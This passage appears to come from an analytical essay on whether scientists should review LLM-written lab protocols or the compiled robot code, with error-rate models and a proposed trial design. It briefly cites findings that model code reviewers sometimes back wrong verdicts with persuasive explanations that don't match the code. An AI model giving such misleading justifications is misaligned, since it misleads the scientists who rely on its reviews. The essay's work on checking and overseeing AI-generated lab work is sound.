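The two methods are equal at h = 0.033, or one hidden error in every 30 protocols. The laboratory should read the protocol if h is lower than that and the code if it is higher. h could plausibly be very low with a well-tested fixed compiler, but the fidelity scores for LabCompiler are a reason not to assume this when a language model writes the device code.

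The published studies can supply rough values for p and c, with s still at 0.10:

| Source of the numbers | p | c | Protocol review is better if h is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosar and colleagues, DOT and C | 0.446 | 0.208 | 0.114 |
| Kemerer and Paulk, designs and code | about 0.65 | about 0.55 | about 0.018 |
| Kosar and colleagues, XAML and C# | 0.351 | 0.386 | Never |

None of these is a true catch rate for laboratory work. Kosar's students answered multiple-choice questions, and the defects in Kemerer and Paulk's designs differed from those in the code. But the last column ranges from "never" to more than one hidden error in every nine protocols, so a laboratory can't choose between the methods from the available evidence.

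The better choice also depends heavily on the reviewer's background. If a biologist who doesn't program catches 80 per cent of errors in a protocol and 20 per cent in code, protocol review is better until h reaches 0.3, three times the rate of visible errors. For an automation engineer who reads both equally well, p equals c, so code review is better if there are any hidden errors.

The formula also assumes that code readers catch visible and hidden errors equally often. A biologist might easily notice a missing incubation in the code but not a reused pipette tip. The c on the right side applies only to hidden errors. If readers caught only 20 per cent of those, and still 60 per cent of visible ones, the break-even point would rise from 0.033 to 0.10, because hidden errors favour reading the code only when the reader would recognise them there.

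A laboratory could have one person read the protocol and another read the code. If they missed errors independently, then in the case with 10 hidden errors per 1,000 protocols, 12 errors would reach the robot, instead of 30 or 44 with a single reader. That might be worthwhile for a dangerous reaction or a protocol that will run every week. But using two readers takes the most time, and each may be less careful knowing that there is another.

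### If models get better, or do the reviewing

Some may argue that stronger models will make so few mistakes that nobody will need to review either protocols or robot code. Two of Ginkgo's 480 plates were seriously flawed, which gives this argument some support, although a schema had already rejected the worst designs.

Reviewing protocols is less worthwhile when errors are rarer. Suppose a review takes 6 minutes and catches 80 per cent of visible errors. If one protocol in ten has a visible error, a reviewer catches one for every 75 minutes of reading on average. If one in a hundred does, catching one takes 12.5 hours. That much reading would be worthwhile to protect irreplaceable patient samples, but not for a food dye experiment.

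Better models could also make reading code the better choice. With the invented catch rates, protocol review is better only if the rate of hidden errors, h, is less than a third of the rate of visible errors, s. If a new model wrote much better protocols, s might fall from 0.10 to 0.01, while h would stay at 0.01 because the compiler had not changed. Protocol review would then leave 12 errors in 1,000 protocols, most of them in the part the reader never sees, and code review would leave 8.

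The other reply is that models can do the reviewing. Anthropic's classifier did far better than its testers, and its performance didn't fall as sessions got longer. A model can check all 266 operations of a compiled synthesis as thoroughly at the end as at the start. But judging a protocol step depends more on context, since a 4 °C incubation can be right in one step and ruinous in the next, whereas a command that deletes a database looks dangerous in almost any project.

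Evidence is more mixed for tasks that require judging a program against its purpose. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) had models decide whether code met a written requirement, and found that they often criticised correct code. More elaborate prompts could make this worse, and the models sometimes supported a wrong verdict with a persuasive explanation that didn't match the code. A scientist who reads such an explanation may be worse off than one who reads none.

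Models can also miss errors, as two of the three validators did in *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols*. *PRISM* cites a finding that leading models missed critical hazards in realistic laboratory scenarios more than 30 per cent of the time. These rates depend on the model and will go out of date, so a laboratory needs to test each new model before relying on it.

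A model could also write tests for the code. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) found that model-written tests caught at most about 30 per cent of faults, even when the models were given a description of the intended behaviour and inputs that triggered the faults. In the example with 50 hidden errors per 1,000 protocols, catching 30 per cent of them would leave 35. The two kinds of review would then let through almost the same number of errors in all, 55 for protocol review and 54 for code review.

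A sensible division of labour would have a model compare the robot code with the approved protocol and a scientist compare the protocol with the purpose of the experiment. The model's task is long, repetitive and has a text to check against. The scientist's task requires knowing what the experiment is for, and some of that may not be written down. In the example, if the model caught only half of the hidden errors, protocol review would leave 45 errors and code review would leave 50.

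### A trial that would settle it

The trial should recruit scientists who run experiments, including enough who program and enough who don't to report the two groups separately. An average over both could hide that a different method suits each group.

Forty scientists could each review 24 experiments from their own field, 12 as protocols and 12 as robot code. Nobody would see the same experiment twice. Half would start with protocols and half with code, as in Heltweg and colleagues' design, so that practice and tiredness affect both formats equally. Everyone would get the same training time in each language, the written procedure beside the protocol or code, and the results of the same automatic checks. They would have the robot's simulator when reviewing code and their usual editor when reviewing protocols.

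Half of the experiments would contain one error. Some errors, such as a missing wash or a tenfold mistake in a volume, would be visible in both formats. Others, such as an incubation dropped in translation, would be only in the code. The organisers would first run every faulty version through the software checks and discard any that fail, because a reviewer would never receive those.

Planted errors are convenient but may differ from real ones. Li and colleagues found that LabCompiler's advantage over ordinary language models was larger on students' own mistakes than on errors the team had introduced. The trial should therefore include some errors that models or scientists made when writing protocols.

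For each review, the organisers would record the time, the decision and the reason. A rejection should count as correct only if the reviewer names the right problem, because someone could reject a protocol that is missing a wash over a harmless stirring speed. The organisers would also count false alarms, and the main result would be the number of errors that reach the robot.

If the true catch rates were 80 and 60 per cent, about 80 reviews of faulty experiments in each format would usually be enough to detect the difference. Forty scientists who each reviewed six faulty experiments per format would provide 240 in each. The extra reviews are there because one person's answers tend to be alike, and to let us analyse the programmers separately. At an average of ten minutes per review, the trial would take 160 hours of scientists' time.

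Some of the scientists should also take part in a longer test that is more like ordinary work, with perhaps 60 protocols spread over several weeks and errors in only three of them. People who know that half the experiments are faulty will read more carefully than they normally would. As in Anthropic's study, the participants shouldn't know exactly what the test is measuring.

The comparison would be more useful if it included a third format, robot code with a plain-English summary written by a language model. A laboratory without a protocol language would probably use this format, and it needs no new standard or compiler. If reviewers did as well with the summary as with XDL, the remaining reasons to use XDL would be its compiler and automatic checks. The summaries would need planted errors too, because a model can describe two washes where the code has one.

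The trial would measure p and c but not h, the frequency of hidden errors, because the organisers decide how many errors to plant. To estimate h, engineers could compile 300 approved protocols and check the resulting code without a time limit. They would expect to find about three errors if h is 0.01 and about 15 if h is 0.05. Each laboratory would have to repeat this for its own compiler, and again after any major change to the software.
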